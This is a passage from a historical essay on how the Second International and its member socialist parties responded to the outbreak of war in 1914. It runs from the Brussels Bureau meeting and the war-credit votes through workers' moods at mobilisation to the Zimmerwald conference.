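Jaurès, who was suffering from a severe migraine, answered for France. He said that his government wanted peace and was trying to restrain Russia. He thanked the Germans for their demonstrations but did not accept what they said about Berlin. He told them that hardly one Frenchman in a hundred thousand would believe that Germany had not known of the ultimatum beforehand. The Russian delegate Ilya Rubanovich later recalled that Jaurès asked Haase whether he was sure the Kaiser had known nothing. Haase said he was absolutely convinced of it, and Jaurès shook his head. The two men liked and trusted each other, but each thought his own government innocent, and under the doctrine of national defence, whether socialists should support their government in a war depended on that question.

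The others spoke mainly of their hopes. Pavel Axelrod, a Menshevik, said that revolution would break out in Russia if there was a war. Glasier reported that the British cabinet wanted peace and that people in Britain did not expect the war to affect them. Only Oddino Morgari of Italy described a conditional threat. The official record of his speech is garbled, but Grimm and Fabra-Ribas both report that he spoke of a general strike in Italy. In Fabra-Ribas's fuller version, the Italian socialists had told their government that they would call one immediately if it supported Austria instead of staying neutral. No delegate from Germany, France or Austria offered anything comparable.

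### What the delegates decided

The delegates spent most of the afternoon discussing the congress. Haase proposed holding it in Paris within ten days or so, to prove that the International was alive. The British disliked the change of date because few of their delegates would be able to come. Angelica Balabanoff, the second Italian delegate, suggested that the Bureau postpone the congress and take its own decisions at once. Jaurès objected strongly, saying that workers needed the confidence a congress would give them and that cancelling it would be a great disappointment. According to Haupt, Jaurès also thought a decision by the Bureau alone would carry no weight, since it could not make any party obey. The delegates chose 9 August, with the British and Italians voting against, and put "The war and the proletariat" first on the agenda. Haase and Adler wanted to leave out questions that divided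 the parties, such as the general strike, but Jaurès replied that it was impossible to avoid the strike question.

Kautsky came closest to seeing the problem when he warned that the congress might not be able to meet in Paris at all and asked the Bureau to take precautions. The delegates agreed that the executive could decide what to do about the congress in that case. They made no such arrangement for the parties, and nobody asked what socialists should do if the war began before 9 August. Kautsky, who had been present, wrote in 1920 that he found this surprising. Balabanoff says in her memoirs that she raised the general strike as a practical question and met with surprise and hostility, but none of the three contemporary accounts mentions this.

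The resolution of 30 July called on workers to intensify their demonstrations and to demand arbitration between Austria and Serbia. German workers were to press their government to moderate Austria, and French workers were to press theirs to hold back Russia. Since 1910 the ISB had also been required to seek agreement on united action among the parties concerned when war threatened. Most of those parties were present on 29 July, but the ISB did not ask them how they would vote if their governments requested money for a war.

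The delegates were still optimistic after the session. On the evening of the 29th, thousands filled the Cirque Royal for the rally, where Jaurès said that French socialists had no need to impose a policy of peace on a government that already practised one. Late that afternoon, the French government had banned a large anti-war meeting that the CGT had called in Paris, and police were beating and arresting workers who arrived for it. Balabanoff recalled that when news came of a partial Russian mobilisation, nobody in Brussels would believe it. Before he took the train home, Jaurès told Vandervelde that the crisis would be another Agadir, with its ups and downs, and would pass like the others.

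### Südekum's letter

Meanwhile, the German government was finding out what the SPD would do. The Chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann-Hollweg, believed the party would support a war in which Russia appeared to be the aggressor, and he wanted to win it over rather than suppress it. The Kaiser was less patient, and on 29 July he noted in the margin of a telegram from the Tsar that he would have all the leaders arrested if the socialist protests continued.

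Haupt says that Chancellor Bethmann-Hollweg called Haase in on 26 July and asked that the party do nothing to give the Russians a pretext. Haase answered that socialists would not allow Germany to support Austria in a war caused by Austrian greed in the Balkans. In Brussels, Haase denied that this conversation had taken place and said that a government representative had merely informed the party. The Chancellor got a more useful answer from Albert Südekum, a deputy on the SPD's right wing. In a letter of 29 July, Südekum assured him that the party planned no general or partial strike, sabotage or similar action, and that the government need not fear any. He said that he had confirmed this with Ebert, Braun, Müller and two other leading members. The next day Bethmann-Hollweg told the Prussian cabinet that it had little to fear from the Social Democrats.

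It is uncertain whether Haase knew of this. In his letter, Südekum mentions that Haase was still in Brussels and refers to a talk with the Chancellor that same morning. One of Südekum's friends describes in his memoirs an afternoon interview, which Haupt places on 28 July, before Haase had left Berlin. If there were two conversations, Haase could have heard about the first. Haupt thinks that if Haase knew nothing, one can speak of a real plot, in which the right wing gave away the party's position while its chairman was abroad threatening governments with the workers' anger.

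The letter was nevertheless true. The SPD had no plan for a strike, and Haase did not claim otherwise in Brussels. Bebel and Ledebour had said so publicly years before. Südekum made the Chancellor certain of it just as the Chancellor was deciding how much risk to take. Haupt argues that this destroyed the socialists' main psychological weapon, the fear that they might act after all.

### 31 July and 1 August

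On 30 July a Berlin newspaper announced that Germany was mobilising. The government confiscated the issue and denied the report, which the SPD believed warmongers had planted. The same day, Rosmer wrote from Paris that a European war no longer seemed imminent and that the crisis might last for weeks.

Russia's general mobilisation became known on 31 July. The German government banned all demonstrations, which were the only means of action the ISB had recommended. That afternoon Südekum drafted a reply for the SPD leadership, which published it the next day. The reply declared that the proletariat had done its duty and that events had been too strong for it. Haupt finds no protest in the text.

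In Paris that evening the CGT's committee was planning a large demonstration with the Socialist Party for 9 August, the day the congress was to open. The committee then learned by telephone that someone had shot Jaurès. Haywood (1914), in *Jean Jaures and the General Strike Against War*, a tribute in an American socialist magazine, describes the killer as a young student "crazed with the war spirit". Rosmer calls him a hired thug but gives no evidence that anyone paid him. An angry crowd filled the street outside Jaurès's newspaper, *L'Humanité*. Someone at a window asked for calm, and people slowly went home.

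Many socialists took Jaurès's murder to mean that war was now certain. It also weakened cooperation between the SFIO and the CGT, which had depended heavily on his authority. Haupt reports that the CGT's committee gave up on a general strike that same evening. The interior minister, Louis Malvy, seems to have heard at once, and on 1 August he told his prefects not to arrest the militants on the *Carnet B*, a list of three or four thousand people whom the police had orders to detain if France mobilised. Jaurès's death did not prevent a strike, since nobody had organised one, but he was the person most likely to have kept the French and German leaders talking.

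The German and French socialists then made one attempt to talk. Hermann Müller, a secretary of the SPD, reached Brussels on 31 July and went on to Paris with Huysmans the next day to see the French socialist deputies. Hendrik de Man, the Belgian who interpreted for him, later recalled that Müller thought it out of the question that the SPD would vote for war credits and expected it to vote against them or abstain. The French answered that they could hardly refuse their government money if Germany attacked. Müller had no authority to commit his party, and the two sides reached no agreement.

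Accounts differ on how much weight to give his words. French socialists came to see them as an assurance that Berlin had broken within three days, while the German side regarded them as one man's opinion. Haupt thinks the purpose of the trip is still unexplained. He suspects that people made so much of the trip during the war because it drew attention away from their own responsibility.

Before leaving Brussels with Müller, Huysmans sent the ISB's last circular to the member parties. In a single sentence, he told them that the Paris congress was postponed until further notice because of the latest developments. France and Germany both ordered general mobilisation that day.

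In mid-July Jaurès had warned the French party that people could act while they watched a storm gather but not once lightning had struck them. When the call-up notices appeared, the parties had watched the crisis grow for nine days but had no common plan, because they had left that to a congress still eight days away. Mobilisation gave the armies control of the railways and telegraph lines, so the German party now depended on Müller getting home to learn what the French intended. The deputies in Berlin and Paris had three days to decide how to vote, and neither group knew what the other would do.

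## How each party decided, August 1914 to May 1915

The German unions settled their position before the SPD did. On 2 August, the day after mobilisation, the General Commission under Legien announced that the unions would call no strikes and press no wage claims while the war lasted. The liberal and Christian unions made similar announcements, and all of them hoped for social reforms in return. The organisations that would have had to run a strike had therefore ruled one out while Socialist deputies were still travelling to Berlin to decide on the credits.

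### The German caucus

Eduard David, a deputy on the SPD's right wing, described the next few days in his diary, published as *Das Kriegstagebuch des Reichstagsabgeordneten Eduard David 1914 bis 1918* (1966). He despised the left and was proud of his own part in the outcome, so his judgements of people need caution. But he wrote within days or weeks of the events, and the diary's editors set his account beside those of other deputies.

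On 1 August Haase was working with Kautsky on a statement justifying a vote against the war credits. He told David that the caucus would never produce a majority for them, and that approving them would be the greatest misfortune that could befall the party. Paul Lensch, then a left-wing deputy, recalled in 1919 that even the reformists had expected a large majority against the credits. David still met six like-minded deputies, including Südekum, in a Berlin café on the afternoon of 1 August, and the next day he and others drafted a declaration in favour.

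The caucus executive met on the morning of 2 August and recommended approval by four votes to two, with Haase and Ledebour against. Hermann Molkenbuhr, one of the four, explained in his diary that December how he had changed his mind. He had gone to the meeting considering only refusal or abstention, but the reasons he could find for either seemed so weak that he did not dare to defend them. He thought the war the greatest disaster that had ever struck humanity and wondered how to limit the damage. The worst result he could imagine was the Tsar's domination of Europe, and he decided for approval when he remembered all the speeches his party had made against tsarism. He was writing four months later, but he had less reason to misrepresent his motives in a private diary than a speaker in parliament would have had.

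The full caucus met on 3 August. Haase reported that the government had told him it had sincerely wanted peace, had welcomed the party's demonstrations and would leave the party's organisation and newspapers alone if the socialists did not fight the government's measures. David, Molkenbuhr, Richard Fischer and Ludwig Frank spoke for the credits. Haase, Ledebour, Lensch, Joseph Herzfeld and Karl Liebknecht spoke against them. Several deputies from the left, including Gustav Hoch and Arthur Stadthagen, had already come round to voting yes.

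Kautsky, whom the caucus had invited as editor of the party's theoretical journal, proposed approving the credits if the government gave guarantees, such as a promise to make no conquests. David asked him privately what the party should do if the Chancellor refused, and Kautsky said it should vote no. David thought the idea insane and wrote that the General Staff would have sent the party's negotiators to an asylum. He may have been right about how the generals would have reacted. In David's account of the debate, only Kautsky proposed asking for anything in exchange for the party's votes, and the caucus did not adopt his proposal.

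Accounts conflict on whether the deputies heard from Müller before they voted. According to David, Müller arrived from Paris during the debate, and Ledebour was thrilled by the hope that the French would refuse the credits. In his account, Müller then reported that the French party's Marxists and Blanquists meant to approve them, and that Sembat thought a joint formula for abstaining would be very difficult, though perhaps not quite impossible. But Wilhelm Dittmann, another deputy, said Müller gave no report. Wolfgang Heine remembered Müller arriving after the vote, and the minutes do not mention Müller. Dittmann had come late to the meeting, which weakens his testimony. It is therefore uncertain whether the Germans voted believing that the French would support their government or without any news from them.

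The caucus approved the credits by 78 votes to 14. Only 92 of the 110 deputies appear in the count, partly because some supporters of the credits had not yet reached Berlin. The party never published the names of the 14, and later lists differ. Ten names, including Haase, Ledebour, Lensch and Liebknecht, appear in all four of the lists that David's editors compare. Heinrich Ströbel, a left-wing editor who attended, put the number of opponents at 16.

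### Discipline, and the declaration

SPD deputies were required to vote as a bloc in the Reichstag. The caucus confirmed that this rule would apply to the war credits, with 24 members opposed, and all 14 opponents of the credits obeyed it the next day. The party's left had long defended discipline against reformists who wanted to act independently, so breaking it over the war would have meant abandoning a principle they had used against the reformists.

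The right wing intended to break discipline if it lost. David writes that if the caucus had decided to refuse the credits, a large number of his colleagues would have voted for them anyway and then let their local parties decide whether they kept their seats. Lensch confirms that Frank had collected written pledges to break discipline. The unanimous vote of 4 August therefore depended on the supporters of the credits winning in the caucus. If the caucus had chosen refusal by the same majority of 78 to 14, the party would probably have split publicly.

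Haase tried to remove the sentence in which the party declared that it would not desert the fatherland in the hour of danger. He called it the hackneyed style of a schoolboy, but David turned him down. As chairman, Haase was expected to read out the declaration, and on the morning of 4 August he told the caucus that he could not, because it went against his convictions. Hoch said he would never forgive him for refusing. After angry scenes, Haase agreed to read it.

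The government also influenced the text. Kautsky had contributed the closing part, including a passage about any attempt to turn the war into one of conquest. The Foreign Office objected because it feared that Britain would take the passage as evidence that Germany meant to violate Belgian territory. Haase suggested a change of wording that satisfied the officials. That afternoon, about two hours before the socialists voted, the Chancellor told the Reichstag that German troops had occupied Luxembourg and had perhaps already entered Belgium, and he admitted that this broke international law.

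In the declaration he read to the Reichstag, titled *The Socialists Support the War* in English, Haase (1914) began by blaming the war on imperialist policies and their supporters. He said the deputies were no longer deciding for or against war, only on the means of defending the country. He said everything was at stake for Germany's future freedom if "Russian despotism", stained with the blood of the best of its own people, won. He claimed the party was acting in line with the International, which had always recognised a nation's right to defend itself and condemned wars of conquest. The party demanded peace as soon as Germany was secure and its opponents were willing.

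He named only Russia as an enemy. He mentioned the French only as "brothers" who had worked with the SPD for peace, and he did not mention Belgium, though most of the German army was about to march through it. His argument suited a war in the east much better than the one the General Staff had planned. But the danger from Russia was more than a pretext. Adolf Hofer, a socialist landowner from East Prussia, told David that evening that Russian troops were already crossing the border near his estate, and that he would not have got out of the province alive if the party had voted no.

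Some of those who voted yes soon doubted that the war was defensive. On 15 August David met a group of right-wing deputies and union leaders, several of whom thought the German government had wanted a preventive war. Philipp Scheidemann, who would later lead the party with Ebert, was convinced of it. David disagreed because he still thought the Russian mobilisation had been the fatal step. None of them suggested withdrawing the party's support. They discussed how to push the left out of the party if it tried to return to opposition.

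Ordinary members knew nothing of the argument in the caucus. Luban, a historian of the German anti-war left, notes that for weeks most of them had heard only about the unanimous vote and Haase's patriotic sentence. An opponent of the war in Leipzig or Stuttgart could not have known that the party's chairman agreed with him.

### The other parties that supported the war

French socialists had a simpler case for national defence. On 30 July their government had ordered its troops to stay ten kilometres back from the frontier, and on 3 August Germany declared war on France. Vaillant, who had campaigned for years for a strike against war, had told a party meeting in Paris on 2 August that socialists would do their duty to their country and the Republic. At Jaurès's funeral on the morning of 4 August, Jouhaux pledged that the workers would answer the call to arms. That afternoon the Chamber passed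 the credits unanimously and without debate. Guesde had led the outcry in 1899 when another socialist, Alexandre Millerand, joined a government in peacetime, but on 26 August 1914, with the German armies advancing on Paris, he and Sembat entered the cabinet.

The Belgian party had even less reason to hesitate, because Germany demanded free passage for its army on 2 August and invaded two days later. The socialists voted for the war credits, and the King made Vandervelde a minister of state. *1914—The Collapse of the Second International* treats this appointment as his entry into the government, but in Belgium the title was an honour that made him an adviser to the Crown. He did not join the cabinet until January 1916.

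In Austria the government had suspended parliament in March 1914 and did not recall it until 1917, so the socialists never had to vote on war credits. Their newspaper, the *Arbeiter-Zeitung*, still celebrated the German party's vote in a leading article of 5 August. The Hungarian party had no seats, because the franchise excluded most workers, and its newspaper also came to support the war. Nobody can say how many Austrian or Hungarian socialists would have opposed credits in a free vote. But neither party was forced to praise the war, and the Basel congress had given both the specific task of opposing an attack on Serbia.

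Britain, which had not been attacked, declared war on 4 August after Germany invaded Belgium. The next day most Labour members of parliament decided to support a war credit of £100 million. Ramsay MacDonald, who wanted to oppose the war, resigned as their chairman, and Arthur Henderson replaced him. The Independent Labour Party, a socialist body affiliated to Labour, continued to oppose the war, as did five of its seven members of parliament, including MacDonald and Hardie. Of the minorities in parties that supported the war, only the British one spoke against it openly from the start. Labour had no equivalent of the SPD rule that forced Haase to vote with the majority, so Hardie did not have to vote with his colleagues.

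### The parties that refused

Serbia was the first country to be attacked. Austria-Hungary began shelling Belgrade on 29 July, and parliament moved south to Niš. The Serbian party had the strongest case of any for voting yes under the doctrine of national defence as Bebel and Jaurès had understood it, but its two deputies, Dragiša Lapčević and Triša Kaclerović, both voted against the war credits. Dušan Popović, one of the party's leaders, later explained that they knew perfectly well that Serbia was defending itself against Austria, but had decided that this conflict was only the start of a general war between imperialist powers, and that the character of the whole war mattered more than Serbia's part in it.

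The Russian Duma met on 8 August. Its Bolshevik and Menshevik deputies, who had sat as rival groups since the previous autumn, agreed on a joint statement against the war and walked out before the vote on the credits. Smaldone, in *August 1914 and World War I*, says they voted no, as many accounts do, but either way their opposition was clear. The deputies already knew how the Germans had voted. Vandervelde soon telegraphed them to urge support for the war against Prussian militarism, and the Bolsheviks refused. In November the police arrested the five Bolshevik deputies, and a court exiled them to Siberia early in 1915. Some prominent Russian socialists abroad, above all Plekhanov, supported the Allies.

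Bulgaria stayed neutral until October 1915, when it joined Germany and Austria-Hungary and invaded Serbia. The country had two socialist parties. The Narrow Socialists under Dimitar Blagoev, strict Marxists who had broken with the reformists in 1903, voted against war credits. The Broad Socialists had also opposed joining the war but were generally more willing to accept it once it had begun.

Italy was allied to Germany and Austria-Hungary but declared itself neutral at the start of August 1914. Its socialists therefore had more than nine months to decide, and they watched what their sister parties did. Südekum came from Germany and Jules Destrée from Belgium to win over Italian opinion, but the party continued to support neutrality. When Benito Mussolini, the editor of its newspaper, called for Italy to enter the war that autumn, the party expelled him. On 20 May 1915 the Chamber gave the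 government emergency powers by 407 votes to 74, and the socialists voted against. Italy declared war on Austria-Hungary three days later. The party's leaders then adopted the formula "neither support nor sabotage" and did not call the national strike that Morgari had spoken of in Brussels.

| Country | Was it attacked? | Did the party have a vote? | What it did | Minority | Joined the government? |
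|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | No. It declared war on Russia and France, after Russia had mobilised | Yes, 110 deputies | Voted for credits | 14 in the caucus, none in public | Not until October 1918 |
| France | Yes | Yes, 103 deputies | Voted for credits | None in the Chamber | Yes, August 1914 |
| Belgium | Yes | Yes | Voted for credits | None in the Chamber | Yes, January 1916 |
| Austria | No. Austria-Hungary attacked Serbia | No, parliament suspended | Its newspaper supported the war | Not measurable | No |
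| Hungary | No. Austria-Hungary attacked Serbia | No seats | Its newspaper supported the war | Not measurable | No |
| Britain | No. It entered after the invasion of Belgium | Yes, about 40 members | Supported credits | Five or so members of parliament | Yes, May 1915 |
| Russia | Disputed. Germany declared war after Russia mobilised | Yes, about a dozen deputies | Refused credits and walked out | None in the Duma that day | No |
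| Serbia | Yes | Yes, two deputies | Voted against credits | None in parliament | No |
| Bulgaria | No. It attacked Serbia | Yes, two rival parties | Narrow Socialists voted against credits | Broad Socialists less firm | No |
| Italy | No. It declared war on Austria-Hungary | Yes, about 50 deputies | Voted against emergency powers | Mussolini and other interventionists, outside the party by 1915 | No |

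### What governments offered and threatened

Germany's political truce was called *Burgfrieden*, after the peace people kept inside a besieged castle. The parties agreed to keep their disputes out of public view and suspend electoral contests, and the Reichstag handed much of its power over economic legislation to the Federal Council, the chamber of the state governments. The Kaiser declared that he no longer knew parties, only Germans. He offered the socialists no ministries, but they got permission to remain a legal movement and small marks of acceptance, such as the sale of *Vorwärts* at Prussian railway stations.

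The threat was just as clear. On 30 July the party executive had sent Ebert and Otto Braun to Zurich, either to escape arrest or to keep its money safe, and from 31 July army commanders could censor newspapers and ban meetings. On 4 August the Centre Party deputy Matthias Erzberger told David that the military feared socialist deputies, and named Liebknecht in particular, might use their parliamentary immunity to lead hunger riots if the war went badly. David assured him that there was no danger of this and that Liebknecht would be called up anyway.

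David wanted much more than toleration. He told Scheidemann on 11 August that the party should accept the monarchy in return for democratic reform of the Prussian franchise, which gave the rich more votes than the poor. But the government had not promised reform, and the socialists had already given it the votes they might have bargained with. Susanne Miller, who edited David's diary, agrees with the historian Arthur Rosenberg that the party's decision to help defend Germany was unsurprising because it fitted Marxist tradition. Rosenberg was surprised that the party accepted the Burgfrieden and gave up all opposition to the government.

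In France the equivalent was the *union sacrée*, or sacred union, a phrase from President Raymond Poincaré's message to parliament on 4 August. It brought French socialists more, including two cabinet posts within the month. Jouhaux sat on a national relief committee alongside a representative of the Archbishop of Paris. British union leaders agreed to an industrial truce in August. In March 1915 the government negotiated with them directly over munitions work, and two months later Henderson became the first Labour member of a British cabinet.

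The French government also held the Carnet B, a list the War Ministry had begun in the 1880s to keep track of suspected spies. Later governments had added antimilitarists, including leaders of the CGT. On 1 August Malvy ordered officials to leave the militants alone, gambling that they would not resist mobilisation and that arresting them might provoke the unrest it was meant to prevent. The militants did not resist, but the order cannot have caused the CGT's decision, because the union's committee had given up the idea of a strike the previous evening, when its members still had reason to expect arrest. Fear may have influenced them then, but the order could only have helped to keep relations good afterwards. The same is true of the cabinet posts, which came three weeks after the French vote and nine months after the British one. The German government's assurance could have influenced the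 deputies' decision, because they heard it on the day they decided and it depended on what they did next.

### Simple rules and awkward cases

Whether a country was attacked only partly explains whether its socialists supported the war. Socialists in Belgium and France supported their countries when they were attacked, and Italian socialists refused to support an attack their government had chosen. But Serbian socialists voted no, and those in Germany, Austria, Hungary and Britain supported wars in which nobody had invaded their countries first. What socialists believed about the threat explains more cases, since the German deputies thought that Russia threatened Germany. But it does not explain the Serbs, who had no doubt that they were under attack, or Scheidemann, who thought that his government had wanted the war and went on supporting it.

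Repression does not explain the decisions any better. If fear of the police had decided the matter, the Russians should have been the first to give in, since they faced exile to Siberia and the British faced very little. The parties that refused to back the war probably did so partly because the state had left them with little to lose. The Serbian, Russian and Bulgarian parties were small, while the SPD had newspapers, buildings, funds and a million members. But the Hungarian party had no seat in parliament and still backed the war, and the Italian party, which opposed it, had about fifty deputies, ran town councils and was close to a large union federation.

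Having more time may have helped the Italian socialists oppose the war. They could see what it was like before they had to vote on it, and their government had to argue in public for attacking its own former ally. But the Serbian socialists had only a few days to decide, while shells fell on their capital, and they still opposed the war. Doctrine does not fully explain the parties' decisions either. The Bolsheviks and the Narrow Socialists were strict Marxists, but so was Guesde, who became a minister, and the Mensheviks in the Duma walked out with the Bolsheviks.

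*The Second International*, a comparative study (Ugur Cinar and Cinar, 2014), traces the disagreement between the German and French parties to differences in their voters, internal structure and unions. The SPD had a great deal to lose at elections and had learned that it lost support when it opposed national causes. Its forerunner's membership fell from 13,147 to 6,225 within a year after it opposed the annexation of Alsace and Lorraine, and the SPD lost almost half its seats in 1907 after it refused to fund a colonial war in Africa. German unions had also suffered from political strikes. After May Day 1906, employers in four cities locked out at least 32,000 workers. French socialists had less hope of winning elections and had to keep on good terms with syndicalist unions that believed in the general strike.

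The party lost less support in the 1907 election than its loss of seats suggests. It fell from 81 seats to 43, but its share of the vote fell only from 31.7 to 28.9 per cent (Matthias and Pikart, *Die Reichstagsfraktion der deutschen Sozialdemokratie 1898 bis 1918*, 1966). Turnout rose so much that the party won more votes than before. It lost seats because more of its opponents voted and because of the electoral system, and few of its own supporters can have deserted it. Still, deputies worry about seats, and those who remembered 1907 had reason to fear an election fought on patriotism.

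The study is persuasive on why the two parties could not agree on a strike. Ugur Cinar and Cinar then argue that, without an agreed plan or mutual trust, each party fell back on its own nation. This second claim is harder to test with the cases they chose, because the two parties differed in their voters, structure and unions but voted the same way on the same day. Testing whether any of these factors decided how a party voted would require including parties that refused to support the war, such as the Serbian or the Italian.

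Ten parties are too few to separate half a dozen possible causes, especially when the causes overlap. The Serbian party was small, poor, doctrinaire and almost without influence, and its vote could reflect any of these. Two of the ten never voted. The parties also did not decide independently, since the Austrian party's newspaper was applauding the German vote and the Italians had seen how the others voted. Historians disagree about how much the German example mattered. Smaldone doubts that many other parties would have refused the credits if the SPD had done so, contrary to the conjecture that a German refusal might have led the French to refuse too. The comparison does show that none of invasion, repression or lack of time was enough by itself to make a party support the war, because for each of these, at least one party faced it and still refused.

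## Workers and anti-war minorities, 1914 to 1923

Socialist leaders who supported the war often said afterwards that their members had left them no choice, and some opponents of the war agreed. Alphonse Merrheim, leader of the French metalworkers' union, later said that French workers, rather than the police, might have killed anyone who resisted in August 1914. If he was right, the deputies were representing their voters, and workers lacked the natural opposition to war that the Stuttgart resolution attributed to them. Nobody polled the workers, so historians have had to rely on what workers did and what observers wrote about them.

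### The mood at mobilisation

Most historians took mass enthusiasm for the war for granted until 1977, when Jean-Jacques Becker published a study of French opinion. Verhey and Kruse explain his method in *Der Erste Weltkrieg 1914–1918*, a German university course. Becker gave little weight to the provincial newspapers because they were censored, and he found the prefects' reports too general. His best source was headteachers' reports to the education ministry. Only a small part survives, covering 607 communes in six departments. To count the teachers' descriptions, Becker grouped them under summary terms and sorted these into three categories (resigned, without strong emotion, and full of spirit).

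When mobilisation was announced, between 52 and 72 per cent of the remarks described resignation, and another 11 to 34 per cent described a mood without enthusiasm. As the men left over the next few days, about half the remarks described determination, often with patriotic spirit, and 10 to 29 per cent still expressed some rejection of the war. The teachers hardly mentioned revenge or the recovery of Alsace and Lorraine. People said that France had to defend itself against a German attack. *Willingly to War. Public Response to the Outbreak of War* (Becker, 2015) attributes the change in mood to the German invasion of Belgium and Luxembourg, and describes the prevailing attitude as resolution and resignation.

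A headteacher could report only what people said and did in front of him. Most French communes were villages, so the reports are probably better evidence about peasants than about factory workers. But the teachers were state employees writing to their own ministry, so they had more reason to exaggerate their neighbours' patriotism than to hide it. That makes the finding of resignation fairly trustworthy.

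Jeffrey Verhey had no comparable reports for Germany, so he relied on a wide range of newspapers. He distinguished six kinds of crowd: curious, enthusiastic, aggressive, panicking, depressed and opposed to the war. In the last week of July, most people on the streets were waiting for news. After mobilisation, cheering crowds formed mainly in the centres of large cities. Elsewhere people queued to withdraw their savings or hunted for spies, and in working-class suburbs and villages families more often wept as the soldiers left. Verhey concluded that wartime propaganda turned a real but much more mixed excitement into a myth of national enthusiasm.

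Newspapers describe public behaviour, and the German ones were by then under censorship. Wolfgang Kruse therefore also read diaries and letters, and often found more despair than enthusiasm in them. A young Social Democrat in Hamburg wrote that most people were as dejected as if they were to be beheaded the next day. A pastor in Moabit, a workers' district of Berlin, thought real enthusiasm was "academic", meaning that it was for educated people who did not have to worry about food. These are individual accounts, and Kruse calls the results partial. He also found that the mood settled within a week or two. A Stuttgart pastor who had first seen only numbness later reported a firm resolve to fight the enemy, even among convinced Social Democrats.

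Evidence from other countries is thinner. Becker thinks Russian workers were much less enthusiastic than the educated classes, and that most peasants did not understand why the army was calling them up. In Austria-Hungary, Germans, Hungarians, Czechs and Poles all rallied to the Emperor, which surprised everyone. Trotsky, who was in Vienna, could find no theoretical explanation and suggested that the recruits were glad to escape the boredom of their lives.

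### Volunteers, conscripts and strikes

Britain had no conscription until 1916, so its volunteers are the best evidence that some people wanted to fight. Becker counts two million and notes that the middle classes were especially well represented. But a man might enlist because he was out of work, his friends had gone or he was angry about Belgium, and the total does not separate these motives. Unemployment was certainly a pressure in Berlin, where the rate more than tripled in the first fortnight of the war, according to 1914-1918-Online's *Labour Movements, Trade Unions and Strikes* (2017).

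On the continent, military service was compulsory. The French army had feared that as many as 13 per cent of those called up would fail to report, but historians usually put the figure at about 1.5 per cent. Russia conscripted around 5.1 million men in the second half of 1914. Peasant conscripts rioted in many rural districts and troops killed hundreds of people, but no organised refusal followed. High compliance shows that the state could count on obedience, but not whether men went willingly, since the alternative was a court martial. In Germany, it is also limited evidence of how the SPD's core supporters responded, because hundreds of thousands of industrial workers were not liable for call-up at first.

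The number of recorded strikes fell sharply in the countries at war and then recovered unevenly:

| Country | 1913 | 1914 | 1915 | 1916 | 1917 | 1918 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1,459 | 972 | 672 | 532 | 730 | 1,165 |
| France | 1,073 | 690 | 98 | 314 | 697 | 499 |
| Germany | 2,127 | 1,115 | 137 | 240 | 561 | 531 |

Weinhauer (2017), in *Labour Movements and Strikes, Social Conflict and Control, Protest and Repression (Germany)*, warns that German strike figures are unreliable. Counts of strikes also omit the number of strikers, which in Germany rose from 14,000 in 1915 to about 670,000 in 1917. Between 1913 and 1915, strikes fell by more than nine-tenths in France and Germany but by only about half in Britain, where the army could not yet conscript strikers. Conscription and military rule, rather than patriotism, therefore probably caused some of the fall in France and Germany.

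The evidence suggests that a minority, mostly middle-class and urban, welcomed the war. Most workers seem to have accepted it, first with dismay and then with some determination, because they believed their country was under attack. Nearly all of them obeyed. Merrheim therefore overstated the case if he meant that French workers wanted war. He may still have been right that they would not have followed him in resisting it, since people who are resigned to a war may not want to be told to let the enemy in.

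### The first opponents

On 2 December 1914 the German government asked the Reichstag for a second war credit. Karl Liebknecht, who had obeyed the party and voted for the first in August, was the only deputy to vote against it. He called the war an imperialist struggle for markets and demanded a quick peace without conquests in a written statement, which the president of the Reichstag refused to enter in the record. His vote made him the best-known opponent of the war in Europe and showed socialists abroad, and many in Germany, that the party was not unanimous.

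Other deputies took longer to oppose the war credits. In March 1915 Otto Rühle joined Liebknecht in voting no, and about 30 more left the chamber. On 21 December 1915, 20 deputies voted no and 22 stayed away. Most of these deputies did not share Liebknecht's revolutionary views. In June 1915, after German business associations had called for large annexations, Haase, Kautsky and Eduard Bernstein, the party's leading reformist thinker, had published an appeal arguing that the war was turning into one of conquest. The 20 who voted no in December gave a similar reason, saying that Germany's frontiers were safe and the government would not renounce conquests. They were applying the same rule as Bebel's generation in 1870, which was to oppose a war of conquest.

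The change in war aims had thus turned them against their own government, and this required no agreement with the French. In March 1916 Haase attacked the emergency budget in the Reichstag. The caucus expelled him and his supporters, and eighteen deputies formed a separate group. After the party drove out the rest of the opposition, the dissidents founded the Independent Social Democratic Party (USPD) at Gotha in April 1917. Its members ranged from Bernstein to Rosa Luxemburg's revolutionary Spartacus group and agreed on little besides peace. The majority SPD continued to support what it called a defensive war, although it too rejected annexations.

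The French opposition grew more slowly, with the German army a hundred kilometres from Paris. At a CGT conference in August 1915, Merrheim and Albert Bourderon, of the coopers' union, proposed a resolution against the war and lost by 79 votes to 26. In the SFIO, a minority around Jean Longuet, Marx's grandson, wanted contact with the German socialists and a negotiated peace but kept voting for credits for most of the war. Longuet's supporters won control of the party only in 1918. In Austria, where parliament was still suspended, Friedrich Adler shot the prime minister, Count Stürgkh, in a Vienna hotel in October 1916 and used his trial to denounce the war and his own party's support for it.

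Casualties alone do not explain this growth. The heaviest losses came at the start of the war, when opposition was weakest. The French army lost some 27,000 soldiers in the Ardennes on 22 August 1914 alone (Uellenberg-van Dawen, *Die deutschen Gewerkschaften und der Erste Weltkrieg*, 2021). People could bear such losses while they expected a short war. By March 1915 the Berlin police were reporting general war-weariness and a growing desire for peace, especially among workers. Kruse thinks this war-weariness was slow to become political partly because propaganda convinced people that military victory was the quickest way to peace.

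### Zimmerwald and Kienthal

Opponents of the war in different countries could not use the International to find one another. The French and Belgian parties refused to meet socialists from the Central Powers while German troops occupied their territory, so the International Socialist Bureau (ISB) did nothing. In the spring of 1915, Oddino Morgari asked Vandervelde to convene the ISB, but he refused. Morgari accused him of holding it hostage, and Vandervelde answered that it was a hostage for freedom and justice. Socialist women from both sides had already met in Berne that March, and socialist youth groups had met there in April.

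The Italian party and Robert Grimm, the Swiss editor who had taken notes at the ISB's last session, then organised a conference without the ISB. It met from 5 September 1915 in the village of Zimmerwald near Berne. To keep it secret, Grimm booked the hotel for a society of ornithologists. *Zimmerwald Conference* (Degen, 2019) counts 38 participants from ten countries, while *Introduction to the Zimmerwald Conference* (Riddell, 2015) gives 42 from eleven. On the way there, the delegates joked that half a century after the First International, all the internationalists in Europe could still fit into four coaches. The British delegates could not attend because their government denied them passports.

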